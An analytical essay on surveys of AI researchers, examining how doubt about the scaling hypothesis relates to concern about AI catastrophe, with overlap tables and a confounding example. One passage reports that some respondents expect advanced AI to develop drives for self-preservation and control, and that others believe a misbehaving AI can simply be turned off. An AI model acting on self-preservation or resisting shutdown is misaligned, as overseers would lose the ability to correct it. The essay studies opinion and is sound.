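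In the survey, 17 per cent of respondents agreed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP. A larger share, 36 per cent, agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

These totals set a minimum for the number of people who thought a catastrophe plausible without agreeing about scaling. Suppose that everybody who agreed about scaling also thought a catastrophe plausible. They would then make up 17 of the 36 percentage points, and the other 19 points would have to be people who did not agree about scaling. If the two groups overlapped less, the figure would be higher:

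| | Both statements | Catastrophe only | Scaling only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 17% | 19% | 0% | 64% |
| Answers unrelated | 6% | 30% | 11% | 53% |
| No overlap | 0% | 36% | 17% | 47% |

So even with the greatest overlap, more than half of those who thought a catastrophe plausible did not think that scaling would be enough.

The calculation treats both percentages as having the same base, which is not quite true because Michael and colleagues left out people who called a statement ill-posed, felt insufficiently informed or preferred not to answer. These people made up less than a fifth of respondents for every statement, and less than a tenth for most. In the worst case, nearly a fifth gave no opinion on catastrophe and everyone gave one on scaling. The 36 per cent then becomes about 29 per cent of the whole sample, and the minimum falls from 19 to about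 12 per cent.

The correlations suggest that the true figure is well above this minimum. Michael and colleagues calculated rank correlations between all pairs of statements. A rank correlation is 1 if the people who agree most with one statement also agree most with the other, −1 if they agree least with the other, and 0 if there is no tendency either way. They list the 20 strongest correlations between statements from different parts of the questionnaire, the weakest of which is 0.28 in size. The correlation between scaling and catastrophe is not on the list, so it must lie between −0.28 and 0.28. If respondents had answered only yes or no, a correlation in this range would mean that between 25 and 35 per cent thought a catastrophe plausible without agreeing about scaling. This is only a rough estimate, because respondents could also agree or disagree weakly.

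Neither statement exactly matches the beliefs at issue. Solving every important problem in NLP is not the same as reaching AGI, and 57 per cent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. At least 40 per cent must therefore have seen large models as progress towards AGI without thinking that scaling would solve everything even in their own field. The statement about catastrophe does not require AGI either. A missile defence system that mistakes a false alarm for an attack, one of Russell and Norvig's examples, could cause one. But some respondents objected that nuclear war was too high a threshold and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

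Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer. On average, respondents expected 47 per cent to agree about scaling, nearly three times the real figure and the largest error in the survey. Someone who overestimates belief in scaling this much may also assume that most people who worry about AI worry because they believe in scaling.

### Two later samples

The poll in which about three quarters of respondents doubted scaling appeared in a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Russell, Brooks and Etzioni, who had argued with one another about superintelligence a decade earlier, all sat on the report's panel. AAAI invited its whole community to take part and received 475 responses (AAAI 2025). Two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were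 students. The introduction does not give a response rate.

TechSpot reports that 76 per cent thought adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. This may not be 76 per cent of all 475 respondents, because people could choose which topics to answer, and only slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, for example. Of those, 62 per cent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and symbols, as in a logic program. This fits the result on scaling, since current large models rely mainly on trained neural networks.

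*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77 per cent of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23 per cent preferred the reverse. If the same people also answered the question about scaling, at least 53 per cent doubted scaling and put acceptable risk first. But a researcher who worries only about biased hiring software could also put acceptable risk first, so these figures do not measure how many people fear a catastrophe.

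A question about stopping research is more revealing, because few people would want to halt AGI research over minor harms. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*, a minority favoured a halt until researchers could fully control such systems, while the majority either opposed a halt or thought it unenforceable. People who thought it unenforceable may still be very worried. All these answers predate the 2026 test results, which may have changed some respondents' minds about scaling.

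In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked about present methods and catastrophe in the same questionnaire. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 per cent) responded. The paper does not give the survey's dates. It defines AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

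27 per cent agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, while 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". So at least half of the sample agreed about catastrophic risks without agreeing that existing paradigms can produce AGI. Some of them may have had no opinion about existing paradigms, since Field offered a neutral answer.

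However, 43 per cent also agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. At least a fifth of the sample must therefore have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. A stricter count of worried doubters would include only people who want researchers to be concerned, do not think the risks are overstated and do not agree that present methods can produce AGI. Based on Field's totals, this group could be anywhere from 7 per cent (77 − 43 − 27) to 57 per cent of the sample.

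Field also asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another said it was the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models. The first respondent was correcting the warnings by doubting current methods, while the second pointed out that the warnings may not depend on those methods.

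### Why doubt and low concern might go together

Some people doubt the scaling hypothesis and still worry about AI catastrophe, as the surveys and Russell's own example show. Doubting scaling therefore does not imply low concern. Doubters could still be less worried on average, but that would not show that doubt reduces worry, because something else might influence both beliefs.

Suppose that 100 researchers have read a lot about AI safety and another 100 have not. Of the readers, 60 per cent believe in scaling and 80 per cent are worried. Of the others, 20 per cent believe in scaling and 30 per cent are worried. Within each group, believers and doubters are equally likely to worry:

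| | Believers | Worried believers | Doubters | Worried doubters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 60 | 48 (80%) | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Others | 20 | 6 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Everybody | 80 | 54 (68%) | 120 | 56 (47%) |

A survey of all 200 people would find that 68 per cent of believers and 47 per cent of doubters are worried, even though believers and doubters within the same group are equally likely to worry. Doubters would still make up slightly more than half of the worried people, because they outnumber believers.

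Field's results may be an example of this. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers gave an average of 3.57 to the statement that existing paradigms can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. They also agreed more strongly that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. A survey with more safety researchers would therefore tend to show a stronger link between the two beliefs, even if there were no link among other researchers. This is weak evidence because the group was tiny. Each of its averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered these questions, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship that funded the survey.

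Familiarity with arguments about safety could be another shared cause. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of those who knew the term less well. Field's abstract overstates how unfamiliar respondents were with safety concepts. It gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

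Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The effect could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation.

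Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four texts to test whether reading changes opinions. One was an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, and another was a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that familiarity produces concern, though a single short text may be too little to change anybody's mind, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

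Longer conversations may have more effect. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine learning conferences. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* explains that Gates described the alignment problem and the argument for instrumental convergence, then asked whether each seemed valid. Someone who doubts the scaling hypothesis could accept both. When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. But the study had no comparison group, and people may misjudge what changed their minds.

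Gates's interviews also show how an interviewer can accidentally make two beliefs look linked. Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. But Gates was less likely to ask people who thought AGI would never happen or who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Anyone who counted the people Gates did not ask as uninterested would find a connection between doubt about AGI and lack of interest that came partly from Gates's choice of whom to ask.

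A person's picture of AI might also shape both beliefs. Field found that answers tended to fall into two patterns. In one, people see AI as a tool without goals of its own, believe its owners can turn it off, and think the risks are overstated. In the other, they expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and want researchers to be concerned. Someone with the first picture could easily doubt that such tools will ever amount to AGI, and might still see little danger even if they changed their mind about scaling.

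Other causes could lead people to hold one belief and reject the other. Michael and colleagues found a small group of opinions, labelled "Deep Learning Pessimism", that combined belief in a possible catastrophe with the view that much of the field's research is worthless or on the wrong track. Someone who distrusts the whole field, as Marcus partly does, may expect it to fall short of AGI and still do great harm. Michael and colleagues also warned that some answers may signal loyalty to a camp, or rejection of one, more than a considered belief. A researcher tired of companies' promises might reject strong claims about both scaling and danger because they sound like hype.

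Expected dates for AGI can connect the two beliefs directly, because someone who gives up on scaling may also expect AGI later and so worry less about the coming decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to find out what separates worried people from sceptics. In April and May 2023, the organisers brought together 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the risk from AI over the next century. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which experts and general forecasters had disagreed widely about threats to humanity. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the project cannot show how common either view is.

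One result suggests that the dispute was partly about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), which draws on an interview with the institute's Ezra Karger, reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent and thinks the risk is the same in every century would put the chance for the next hundred years at only about 2 per cent. In a survey about this century, they would appear to be a sceptic, although they might accept every argument about what a misaligned superintelligence would do.
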